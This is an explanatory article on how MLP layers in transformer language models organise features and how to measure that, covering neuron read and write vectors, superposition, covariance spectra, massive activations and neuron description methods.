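# How MLP Layers in Language Models Organise Features, and How to Measure It: Neurons, Spectral Entropy and Representation Manifolds

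## What an MLP layer computes and what counts as a feature

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. Nearly all current models are transformers, which stack dozens of blocks of the same design. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, which then transforms the vector at each position separately. Many papers call the MLP layer the feed-forward network, or FFN.

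About two thirds of a typical model's parameters are in its MLP layers. In the classic design, if the vectors passed between layers have d entries, attention uses four d × d matrices, which have 4d² parameters in total. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives four hidden units per dimension as typical for an MLP layer, so the layer's two 4d × d matrices have 8d² parameters. Much of what a model has learned is therefore probably in the MLP layers, and mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computation produces its behaviour, has to explain how they organise it. That requires a simple formula for the layer and a harder decision about what counts as one learned feature.

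### The block and the residual stream

Each token position carries a vector of d numbers through the model. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one block as two additions:

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Both layers compute something from the vector and add the result back to it, so at any depth the vector equals the token embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. A layer can erase something from the stream only by adding its negative.

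A normalisation step rescales the stream before an MLP layer uses it. For a fixed input, this step is close to dividing by a single number, and the neighbouring weights can absorb the rest, so most treatments omit it from their formulas. Below, x is the normalised vector that enters the layer.

### The plain layer

The older form of the layer has two weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them (bias terms omitted):

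MLP(x) = W_down σ(W_up x)

W_up turns the d entries of x into a longer list of D hidden values. The function σ then acts on each hidden value separately. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero; GELU is similar but smoother. W_down maps the D results back to d entries.

It helps to take the matrices apart. Row i of W_up is the read vector rᵢ of neuron i, and column i of W_down is its write vector wᵢ. The neuron's activation is aᵢ = σ(rᵢ · x), a single number that is large when x points along the read vector. The whole layer is then a weighted sum:

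MLP(x) = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a_D w_D

A layer with two-dimensional input, three neurons and ReLU is small enough to work by hand. Let x = (1, 2).

| Neuron | Read vector | Pre-activation | Activation | Write vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 2 | 2 | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |
| 3 | (1, −1) | −1 | 0 | (5, 0) | (0, 0) |

The contributions add up to (2, 3), which the layer adds to the residual stream. Neuron 3 has by far the longest write vector but contributes nothing, because its read vector does not match this input. The weights determine the full range of what a layer could write, but we need a specific input to find its actual output.

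Each neuron's write vector is fixed after training, and the text changes only how much of it the neuron adds to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore treat a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to the residual stream to push a model's behaviour in some direction.

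### The gated layer

Most recent open models, including the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, use a form with a third matrix:

MLP(x) = W_down(σ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Each neuron now has two read vectors, a gate vector gᵢ and a linear vector uᵢ, and its activation is the product σ(gᵢ · x)(uᵢ · x). *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) defines a neuron's activation as this scalar, which still multiplies the neuron's write vector to give the neuron's contribution to the layer's output. Mixture-of-experts models have many such MLPs in each block and send each token through a few of them, but the same formula applies within each MLP.

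A neuron in a gated layer can subtract its write vector from the stream, which a neuron in a plain layer with ReLU can't do because its activation is never negative. For example, if x = (1, 2) again, with gate vector (0, 1), linear vector (1, −1) and write vector (1, 1), the gate score is 2 and the linear score is −1. The usual σ in a gated layer is Swish, defined as z / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns the gate score into about 1.76. Multiplying this by the linear score gives an activation of about −1.76, so the neuron subtracts about 1.76 times its write vector from the stream.

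Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, note that Swish dips slightly below zero for negative inputs, so a weakly negative gate lets through a small activation with the sign reversed instead of shutting the neuron off. They also note that flipping the signs of both the linear read vector and the write vector leaves the neuron's output unchanged. The sign of a gated neuron's activation is therefore a convention, and can be interpreted only together with the write vector.

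In a plain layer, the pre-activation is W_up x and the post-activation is σ(W_up x). The terms are more ambiguous in a gated layer, which has two sets of hidden values before the product. *NerVE* (Jha and Reagen, 2026), a framework for measuring how variance spreads inside MLP layers, uses W_gate x as the pre-activation and the product as the post-activation.

### Why the neuron axes are special

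A vector of hidden activations is a point in a space with one axis per neuron. Whether those axes are worth studying depends on the architecture.

In theory, the individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning. If we apply any rotation R to everything the layers write into the stream, and undo it in every matrix that reads from the stream, each neuron computes (W_up Rᵀ)(Rx) = W_up x. Each neuron's score is therefore unchanged and the model produces the same output, even though the stream's coordinates now hold different values. Elhage and colleagues conclude that the stream has no privileged basis.

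The hidden values can't be rotated in the same way, because σ acts on each one separately. If two neurons have pre-activations (1, −1), ReLU gives (1, 0). Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The rotation has therefore changed the computation. Renumbering the neurons doesn't change the computation but mixing them does, which is what it means to call the neuron axes a privileged basis.

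W_down mixes the neuron activations to produce the layer's *output*, which is in the coordinates of the residual stream. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes MLP activations, which have a privileged basis, from MLP outputs, which do not. Papers sometimes use "MLP neurons" loosely to mean coordinates of the output.

The argument about the residual stream concerns what the architecture requires, but training can lead to a different result. In trained models, some coordinates of the stream have unusually large values. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) tentatively attributes this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which adjusts its step size separately for each coordinate.

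A privileged basis encourages features to align with individual neurons during training but doesn't guarantee it, so a neuron may still have no clear meaning. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes a privileged basis as the minimum needed before it makes sense to ask what a neuron represents.

### Features, polysemantic neurons and superposition

A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that the model both represents and uses, such as the text being in French or a bracket still being open. A property must meet both conditions to count. If it leaves a trace in the activations but changing that trace never affects the output, the model represents the property without using it. Barez and colleagues include both conditions when they define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts a concept and is causally relevant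 to it.

That still leaves open which properties count as features. Elhage and colleagues admit that they have no definition they are confident in, and they consider three. The first counts any function of the input, which would make "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat", and that seems wrong. The second counts only properties that people understand, which would exclude an unfamiliar regularity in chemistry that a network had learned. The third, which they use as a working definition, counts any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They concede that this is slightly circular, and it is also hard to check on the particular model being studied.

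A neuron is polysemantic when it responds to several apparently unrelated things. The standard example is a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, which Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe in *Zoom In*. Polysemantic neurons make a network's wiring hard to follow. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. However, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that whether a neuron counts as polysemantic can depend on what one treats as a single concept, and that responses that seem unrelated may turn out to share a regularity once one knows what the neuron's output is for.

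One proposed explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly orthogonal directions. High-dimensional spaces have room for many such directions. A plane has very little room, but three features placed 120 degrees apart in it show the mechanism. When only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the dot product with its own direction is 1, and the dot products with the other two directions are −0.5, which a ReLU sets to zero. When features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, the dot product with each of their directions is only 0.5. The scheme works as long as features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

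When features are directions, there is an exact test for superposition. The representation is in superposition if WᵀW has no inverse, where W is the matrix whose columns are the feature directions. This is always the case when there are more features than dimensions.

Polysemanticity is a property observed in neurons, and superposition is a proposed explanation for it, but the literature often conflates the two. Barez and colleagues caution that polysemantic neurons alone do not establish superposition, and Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread its best-known examples.

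### Neurons, directions or manifolds

Researchers therefore disagree about which object in the model to treat as a feature, and there are three main candidates.

Neurons are the units that the architecture itself keeps separate, and finding them doesn't require training a second model. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) presents the case against using them as the unit of analysis, then contests it. That case rests on three observations: neurons fire on unrelated inputs, representations seem to change from layer to layer, and some computations, such as recalling a fact, seem to involve many neurons at once.

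A learned direction is a combination of neurons, or of residual-stream coordinates, that a training procedure finds. The approach is based on the linear representation hypothesis, under which the dot product of a feature's direction φ with the activation vector measures how strongly the feature is present, and adding a positive multiple of φ strengthens it. In the strong version of the hypothesis, every activation vector is approximately a weighted sum of such directions, while in the weak version only some concepts are represented this way. Learned directions can represent features in superposition, which single neurons cannot, but a researcher who uses them is studying an approximation of the layer.

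A manifold is a curve or surface in activation space along which a feature's value varies continuously. For example, the hours of the day might lie on a circle.

These candidates are nested, since a neuron is a direction that lies along an axis, and a direction is a straight manifold. People could agree that manifolds are general enough and still disagree about whether the extra generality is useful.

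### Covariance, eigenvalues and principal directions

One can also ask a cruder question, which takes no side in that dispute: over how many directions do a layer's activations spread?

A scatter plot can show each token as a dot, with neuron A's activation on the horizontal axis and neuron B's on the vertical axis. If four tokens are at (5, 5), (1, 1), (4, 2) and (2, 4), the dots are centred on (3, 3) and spread further along the rising diagonal than across it.

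The covariance matrix describes this shape. It equals XᵀX / (N − 1), where N is the number of tokens and each row of X is one point minus the average of all the points. The diagonal entries are the variances of the two neurons, here 10/3 each. The off-diagonal entry, here 2, is positive because A and B tend to rise together.

The first principal direction is the line along which the cloud is longest, the second is the longest line at right angles to the first, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, which the matrix stretches without turning. Each has an eigenvalue equal to the variance along it. In the example, the rising diagonal has eigenvalue 16/3 and the falling one 4/3, so their shares of the total variance are 0.8 and 0.2. The two neurons have equal variances, and those variances alone don't show that four fifths of the variation lies along a single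 line.

A real layer has thousands of neurons and as many eigenvalues. The full list of eigenvalues is the layer's spectrum, and spectral entropy summarises their shares of the total in one number.

Some questions in the debate about features can't be answered from the spectrum. Rotating the cloud of activations leaves every eigenvalue unchanged, so the spectrum doesn't show whether variance lines up with neurons. Principal directions are orthogonal, so there can't be more of them than dimensions, and they can't match a set of features in superposition one for one. A ring of points has two equal eigenvalues, even though one angle is enough to specify any point on it.

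### Ablation and the stages of training

Ablation means setting a component to zero, or to its average over some dataset, and seeing how the output changes. In the three-neuron layer above, zeroing neuron 2 changes the output from (2, 3) to (0, 1). If neuron 2 averages 0.5 over ordinary text, mean ablation gives (0.5, 1.5) instead. Researchers often prefer the average because setting an activation to exactly zero may give later layers an input they rarely receive.

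The weights come from several rounds of training. Pretraining fits the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which produces the base model. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on the same task with a much smaller set of prompts and answers worth imitating. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes answers, an automatic check such as a unit test or a known solution scores them, and training makes the passing answers more probable.

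Later training stages, such as fine-tuning, normally don't change the network's architecture. Neuron 512 of layer 10 in a fine-tuned model can therefore be matched to neuron 512 of layer 10 in the base model, and their read and write vectors can be compared, though the two neurons may no longer have the same function.

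## Which activations to record, on what text, and how many

Most ways of examining an MLP layer begin with a table of numbers, with one row per token and one column per neuron or coordinate. A researcher fills the table by running text through the model and copying values out with a hook, a small function that runs whenever a chosen part of the network does. A bad choice of hook position, text or number of rows can make a layer look simpler than it is.

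### Four recording points

The residual stream of Llama 3 8B, a widely studied open model, has 4,096 coordinates, and each MLP layer has 14,336 neurons. There are four usual places to record activations.

| Recording point | Columns | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation | 14,336 | How strongly does each input match a neuron's read vector? |
| Post-activation | 14,336 | Which neurons fire on which tokens, and how does their variance spread? |
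| MLP output | 4,096 | What does this layer add to the stream? |
| Residual stream | 4,096 | What can later layers read from all the layers so far? |

Comparing pre-activations with post-activations from the same tokens shows what the nonlinearity does to the variance. In a gated layer, however, if the pre-activation is W_gate x, as in Jha and Reagen, the change includes the effects of both σ and the multiplication by W_up x.

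Post-activations are the right ones to record for questions about neurons, but some of their variation doesn't affect the layer's output. W_down maps 14,336 numbers to 4,096, so it discards at least 10,240 independent directions in the hidden space. The MLP output excludes that variation but mixes the neurons together, which may be why Arora and colleagues needed circuits about 100 times larger when they built them from outputs instead of activations.

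Many published results about a model's "representations" concern the residual stream. For example, *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) mainly measured the final layer's vector for the last token of each sequence. Attention layers also contribute to that vector, so a change in its spectrum is not direct evidence about MLP neurons.

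Papers can also measure "compression" on different matrices. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) computes effective rank, an entropy-based count of the directions in use, from covariances between token positions. A low value means that positions vary together, and it isn't comparable with a count over neurons.

### Which tokens and which text

Li and colleagues chose the last token because it can draw on the whole context and because the model predicts the next token from it. That suits a study of prediction, but an MLP layer processes every position, and recording only the last token yields one row per prompt. If all the prompts end in a question mark, the recordings also cover only one kind of token.

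The alternative is to treat every token as a separate row, as Jha and Reagen do. This hides differences between positions, which can be large. When they split the tokens of a small GPT-2 model into early, middle and late groups, the pre-activations of the three groups spread over similar numbers of directions. After the GELU nonlinearity, the activations of late tokens spread over roughly twice as many directions as those of early tokens, mostly because of the deeper layers. Two recordings can therefore differ just because one used longer prompts.

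The covariance matrix of a layer's activations depends on the text as well as the model. Neurons that respond to French will hardly vary on Python code, so a narrow text can make a layer look low-dimensional. A broad mixture resembling the pretraining data is the sensible default for claims about a layer in general, while claims about one task need text from that task.

### Subtracting the mean

If a researcher doesn't subtract the mean activation before computing the covariance matrix, the largest eigenvalue also reflects how far that mean is from the origin.

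In the earlier example of four tokens centred on (3, 3), the rising diagonal has 80% of the variance after the mean is subtracted. Without that step, the eigenvalues of XᵀX are 88 and 4, and the diagonal's share rises to 96%, even though the points have not moved relative to one another. The error can be severe for post-activations in a plain ReLU layer, because they are never negative and every neuron that isn't silent has a mean above zero.

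Centring does discard something real, since the mean may act as a constant bias on later layers. It is worth saving the mean separately.

### Why a small sample looks low-dimensional

After centring, the rows sum to zero, so each row is minus the sum of the other N − 1. The centred activations of N tokens therefore span at most N − 1 dimensions, and their covariance matrix has at most N − 1 nonzero eigenvalues.

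Suppose we record 2,000 tokens from a layer with 14,336 neurons. The covariance matrix of these activations can have at most 1,999 nonzero eigenvalues, so no measure of dimension based on its spectrum can exceed 1,999, or 14% of the width, even if the layer uses every direction equally. A researcher could easily report that the layer uses under 14% of its capacity when that figure comes entirely from the sample size.

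Having more tokens than neurons removes the forced zeros but not the distortion. Suppose that all 14,336 activations are independent and have a true variance of 1, so that every true eigenvalue is 1. The Marchenko–Pastur law, a theorem about large random matrices, gives the range of the nonzero eigenvalues that we would actually measure:

(1 − √γ)² to (1 + √γ)², where γ = D / N

Here D is the number of neurons. The same law gives an expected participation ratio (the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares) of about D / (1 + γ), whereas the true value in this example is 14,336.

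| Tokens | Tokens per neuron | Range of nonzero eigenvalues | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.14 | 2.8 to 13.5 | 1,755 |
| 14,336 | 1 | 0 to 4 | 7,168 |
| 28,672 | 2 | 0.09 to 2.9 | 9,557 |
| 143,360 | 10 | 0.47 to 1.73 | 13,033 |
| 1,433,600 | 100 | 0.81 to 1.21 | 14,194 |

The measured spectrum looks steeper than the true one because the layer has about 103 million pairs of neurons, and chance gives each pair a small correlation in the sample. The first principal direction is by definition the one with the most measured variance, so it picks out the largest combination of these chance correlations. Large eigenvalues therefore come out too large and small ones too small.

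Unlike independent noise, real activations can have most of their true variance in a few directions. A modest sample can then estimate those directions well, though the many small eigenvalues remain unreliable. However, neighbouring tokens in a document resemble one another, so 100,000 tokens from twenty documents contain less information than the same number from two thousand.

Jha and Reagen tested subsampling on GPT-2, whose MLP layers have 3,072 neurons. With 10% of the tokens in a batch, spectral entropy was off by no more than 2%, and the post-activation participation ratio was off by about 10%. They recommend subsampling over computing only the largest eigenvalues, which gave much larger errors. But the error in the post-activation participation ratio was higher with more tokens, at 34% with a quarter of the batch and 30% with half. Sampling noise alone should shrink as the sample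 grows, so I would not treat 10% as a safe rule. It is safer to recompute the result on nested samples of increasing size and check whether it stabilises.

### Massive activations and the first token

A few tokens can distort a spectrum however large the sample is. In most current models, a few residual-stream coordinates take values hundreds or thousands of times larger than usual on a small number of tokens. These values are called massive activations, and they usually occur on the first token in the sequence. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, tested nearly every vocabulary item in seven Llama and Qwen models and found that over 98% produced massive activations in first position. The same items rarely did so elsewhere, although full stops and line breaks sometimes do.

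The first token can attend only to itself, so early attention layers apply the same linear map to it whatever text follows. This map pushes it towards a particular direction. An early MLP layer contains a few neurons whose gate and linear read vectors both respond to that direction. Each neuron's activation is the product of two large scores, so it grows roughly with the square of the input. The neurons' write vectors are concentrated on a few coordinates, and the residual stream carries the resulting spike through the middle of the model until a late layer adds a vector of opposite sign.

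*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also traces the spike to one early layer, and finds that the normalisation step before the MLP contributes by amplifying the first token. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies the trigger in Llama 3.2 1B as coordinate 894 of the MLP input, which averages about 8.8 on the first token. The spike in that model comes almost entirely from neuron 1417. Five other models have a similar trigger coordinate, and in each of them two or three neurons produce the spike.

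Sun and colleagues model the gate as almost linear for these tokens, but Mao and colleagues found this approximately true in only one of their six models. Both groups still place the source in a few MLP neurons.

A spike on one token per prompt can account for most of the total variance. Suppose each prompt has 128 tokens, and all 4,096 stream coordinates have variance 1 on ordinary tokens, but one coordinate equals 1,000 on the first token. The spike adds (1/128)(127/128)(1,000²), or about 7,750, to that coordinate's variance, while the ordinary variance across all coordinates adds up to 4,096. That coordinate then has about 65% of the total variance because of fewer than 1% of the tokens, which sharply lowers spectral entropy. Subtracting the mean does not remove this variance.

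The danger depends on where the activations are recorded. Normalisation shrinks the spike before it enters each later MLP layer, and leaves first tokens from different prompts with almost the same input vector. Hidden activations in the middle layers should therefore contain a tight cluster of first tokens instead of enormous values. The layers that create or cancel the spike are exceptions, because their own neurons produce it. In the residual stream, the spike persists through all the layers between its creation and its cancellation.

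### Attention sinks and compression valleys

Attention sinks and compression valleys also involve this token. An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. A compression valley is a drop in the entropy of the residual stream in the middle layers, followed by a recovery near the end.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* that massive activations cause both. In six models run on 7,500 maths problems, they found that entropy fell and sinks appeared at the depth where the first token's vector grew. Layer-to-layer changes in that vector's length correlated with changes in entropy (−0.9) and with changes in the share of attention heads that had a sink (0.58).

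They also prove that a first token with a large enough vector forces entropy down. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of the others. The squared projections of all the tokens onto the first token's direction add up to M + αR, where α is between 0 and 1 and measures how well the other tokens line up with that direction. The leading direction is the one with the largest such sum, so its share of the total is at least (M + αR) / (M + R). In the 128-token example, M is about 1,000,000 and R about 520,000, so the share is at least about 66% even when α is zero. If the first token's vector were ten times longer, the share would be at least about 99.5%.

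To test the cause, they removed the first MLP layer's contribution to the first token in Llama 3 8B. Entropy then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02, and the attention sinks disappeared. They propose that models mix information between tokens in early layers, compress it in the middle and refine it at the end.

I think the evidence for a compressed stage is weaker than it looks. The theorem holds for any matrix with one enormous row, whatever the other rows contain, and the paper's entropy measure includes the first token and does not subtract the mean, so a valley in entropy doesn't show that the model has compressed the vectors of ordinary tokens. The paper also reports that simple classifiers work best on middle-layer vectors, which fits its theory but doesn't rule out other explanations. Remeasuring the entropy without the first token would test this more directly.

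The link to sinks is also less general than the ablation suggests. When Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with a second normalisation step at the output of each block, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, but their measure of how common sinks are fell only from 46.0% to 44.7%. Existing models may rely on massive activations to form sinks, but a model can learn to form them in another way.

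### What the usual remedies throw away

The simplest remedy is to run the full prompt and then delete the first token's row before analysing the activations. This discards whatever the model stores at that position and does not remove spikes on punctuation, but it leaves every other activation unchanged.

A researcher could instead delete the special beginning-of-sequence token that many models add to the prompt. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that this makes massive activations disappear in Gemma 7B and two Gemma 2 models. But it also worsens the predictions of every Gemma model tested, so the recordings no longer show the model in its normal state. Models such as Qwen3 add no such token, and the spike appears on whichever word comes first.

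Researchers can instead delete the affected coordinates, which keeps every token but loses anything those coordinates represent on ordinary text. Clipping large values keeps every token and coordinate, but it requires an arbitrary threshold and distorts the geometry. Scaling each token's vector to length one removes differences in size, including any that carry information, and leaves the spike tokens as a cluster of nearly identical points. Scaling each neuron to variance one stops a few neurons from dominating but gives a nearly inactive neuron the same weight as a highly active one.

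For most questions about MLP neurons, I would delete the rows and report the result with and without them. Any difference between the two comes from a few special tokens.

### A recording protocol

1. Choose the recording point from the question. For neurons, record the input to W_down, which is the post-activation in both plain and gated layers.
2. Use varied documents of equal token length, and keep the text and tokenisation fixed across any models being compared. Exclude padding.
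3. Run each sequence normally, including its beginning-of-sequence token if the model expects one. Afterwards, set aside the first position and any other token with an extreme norm.
4. Aim for at least ten tokens per neuron, or about 143,000 for a width of 14,336, drawn from many documents. More is better if the small eigenvalues matter.
5. Accumulate the sum of the activation vectors and the sum of their outer products, in double precision, instead of storing every row. The matrix for one layer of this width takes about 1.6 gigabytes.
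6. Subtract the mean when forming the covariance matrix, and save the mean.
7. Repeat the calculation on a quarter and a half of the documents, and with the excluded tokens restored. Publish those numbers beside the main result, together with the recording point, the token count and the exclusion rule.

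## Reading the layer one neuron at a time

A table of post-activations has one column per neuron, and the simplest analysis tries to work out what a neuron does from its column alone. The usual way of thinking about a neuron's role comes from Geva and colleagues, who described MLP layers as key-value memories in 2021. In their account, the read vector is a key, the activation measures how well the input matches that key, and the write vector is the corresponding value. The layer returns a blend of many values, each in proportion to its match. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) recount in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* that Geva and colleagues added in 2022 that a write vector is an update that makes a small set of related tokens more probable.

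A neuron therefore has an input side, the text that makes it fire, and an output side, the vector it adds to the residual stream. Studying only the input side can make a neuron seem jumbled when its output is simple, and much of the recent argument over neurons depends on this difference.

### What makes a neuron fire

To study the input side, a researcher runs a large, varied body of text through the model and keeps the passages where the neuron's activation is strongest. For a neuron in a gated layer, the researcher makes two lists, one for the most positive activations and one for the most negative, because the neuron adds its write vector when its activation is positive and subtracts it when its activation is negative. Cammarata calls each sign a pole of the neuron and counts the two poles separately.

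A strongly negative activation usually comes from a positive gate score and a negative linear score, but Swish's dip below zero can also produce weakly negative activations. Saving the gate score along with the activation lets researchers tell the two cases apart.

In a recording of ten million tokens, the fifty with the strongest activations are only 0.0005% of the total. Listing only these can make a neuron look more selective than it is, so it is worth adding random samples from weaker levels of activation.

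### What a neuron adds

In its last step, a language model multiplies the final residual vector by an unembedding matrix U, which has one column per vocabulary token. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Multiplying a neuron's write vector w by the same matrix gives the vocabulary readout z = wU, whose entries show which tokens the neuron promotes or suppresses.

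Suppose w = (1, 1) and the vocabulary has three tokens. The last two columns show what the neuron adds to each logit when its activation is 1.76 or −1.76, ignoring the final normalisation.

| Token | Column of U | Readout | At 1.76 | At −1.76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (2, 1) | 3 | +5.28 | −5.28 |
| the | (0.5, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| blue | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1.76 | +1.76 |

The neuron promotes "Paris" at one pole and "blue" at the other, so the bottom of the readout matters as much as the top.

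Even a random vector has some highest-scoring tokens, and a person can usually find a theme in a short list. Avrahamy and colleagues use kurtosis to check whether a readout is unusually concentrated. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If a write vector raises the score of one token in a hundred and leaves the others unchanged, the kurtosis is about 98.

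Avrahamy and colleagues tested this on write vectors that earlier researchers had already linked to a single concept. The median such vector had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama 2 7B, and 95% in OLMo 7B. High kurtosis therefore suggests that a neuron has a clear function, but a neuron with low kurtosis may still have a clear function other than promoting particular words.

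The direct readout also depends on later layers leaving the write vector unchanged. This is a fair approximation near the end of the model but a poor one near the beginning. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced a correction, now known as the J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Elie describes the measurement in *J-space, open models*, an informal write-up of tests on open models. The method is to nudge the residual stream at one layer, record how the final layer's vector changes, and average the response over many positions and prompts. The averages form a matrix J for that layer. Applying J to w before multiplying by U gives the neuron's typical readout after the later layers have acted on w.

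Because J is an average, the J-lens can miss an effect that depends on context. For example, if an attention layer uses a neuron's output only when the prompt contains code, that effect will nearly vanish in an average over ordinary prose.

### Writing a description and scoring it

A language model can turn the strongest passages and the readout into a short description. A second model receives the description and some new text, but not the activations, and predicts how strongly the neuron will fire on each token. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. For the Llama neurons that Arora and colleagues studied, Choi and colleagues had generated 20 descriptions of each one and kept the description that gave the best predictions.

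A description can score fairly well even if it omits half of what a neuron responds to. Suppose that a neuron fires equally strongly on "Colorado" and "tornado", and that its activations on five tokens are (0, 5, 0, 5, 0). A description that mentions only Colorado might lead to the prediction (0, 5, 0, 0, 0), which still has a correlation of 0.61 with the real activations. *NeuronScope* (2026) makes a related criticism of existing methods, arguing that forcing a single description onto a neuron with several distinct triggers produces a vague generalisation.

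Two other tests are common. In detection, a judge model uses the description to decide whether the neuron fires anywhere in a passage. In input synthesis, a model writes new text from the description, and the researcher measures whether the neuron fires on it. A vague description is unlikely to pass the synthesis test, but a description can pass even if it omits other functions of the neuron.

The first large attempts gave discouraging results. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL and scored each description by how well it predicted the neuron's activations. According to Cammarata, who started that project, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable by the team's most generous measure. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) had a human rate neurons from a small one-layer model. The median neuron scored 0 out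 of 14, which meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Bricken and colleagues concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and much of the field moved to studying learned directions.

Those scores aren't directly comparable with the recent ones below, because the models, the tools for describing neurons and the definition of success have all changed since 2023. We therefore can't tell from the difference how much of the improvement comes from cleaner neurons.

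### The "John" neuron

Shone and Dunlap revisited the case against neurons by using the J-lens to interpret their write vectors. Their leading example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It fires on a prompt about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel (John), and it adds the token "John" in both cases. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, and the automated description of when it fires doesn't mention what the two prompts have in common.

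A researcher could easily miss the connection in this example, because the gate opens only when the neuron's activation is negative, so the neuron adds −w. A list of the tokens that w promotes would have suggested the opposite of the neuron's actual effect.

It is less clear that this neuron has only one function. An evangelist and a piece of software share nothing but a name, so the neuron has two functions if we count concepts but only one if we count outputs. Counting outputs is more useful for predicting how the neuron affects the next token, but tracing how the model recognised the Gospel question still requires knowing that the same neuron can fire on a question about passwords.

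More generally, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Since a write vector is fixed, a neuron that adds two unrelated concepts must add both whenever it fires at that pole, and later layers have to compensate for the unwanted one. The finding suggests that this is rare in trained models. It doesn't show that 99% of neurons respond to only one kind of input. A contribution that never turns into recognisable tokens would also be hard to judge with this method.

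Shone and Dunlap next moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. This answers the objection that representations change from layer to layer, which would make neurons in different layers hard to compare. Comparing their write vectors is therefore reasonable, at least as a first approximation.

### Dividing one neuron's weights

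If a neuron does have several functions, its weights may contain several readable parts. Avrahamy and colleagues built a method called ROTATE to find them without running any text through the model. It works as follows:

1. Start with a neuron's weight vector w and a random vector h.
2. Reflect w using the matrix R = I − 2hhᵀ / |h|², which changes its direction but not its length.
3. Adjust h until the reflected vector has a vocabulary readout with high kurtosis, with a penalty for turning too far from w.
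4. Save the result, which they call a vocabulary channel, and mask the tokens that stand out in its readout.
5. Repeat, so that the next search has to find something new.

They ran 50 rounds on each weight vector for 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B. To test a channel found in the gate vector, they had a language model describe it and then write texts that matched the description and texts that didn't. A channel passed if the matching texts activated the neuron significantly more strongly than the others. Between 46% and 71% of the channels passed, depending on the layer, compared with 33% to 49% of directions from sparse autoencoders and 17% to 25% for a random baseline. In direct comparisons, descriptions assembled from the channels won two to three times as often as descriptions based on the passages that activated the neuron most strongly.

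These results support reading the weights as well as the activations, since a rare trigger may never appear among the passages that activate a neuron most strongly. However, between 29% and 54% of the channels failed a fairly lenient test. The number of channels also doesn't show how many functions a neuron has, because the researchers chose to run 50 rounds. Some channels may describe responses that the weights allow but ordinary text rarely triggers.

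### From single neurons to a circuit

The final step is ablation, which tests whether the model uses what the neuron adds. Removing one neuron often changes little because other neurons have similar effects, so researchers usually test a group. A circuit is a set of components and connections that accounts for the model's behaviour on some task.

Arora and colleagues looked for circuits for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Given "The parents", the model should give "are" a higher logit than "is". Some sentences have a distracting noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs of singular and plural examples to choose the neurons and 40 held-out pairs to test them. They measured the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the same verb in the wrong number.

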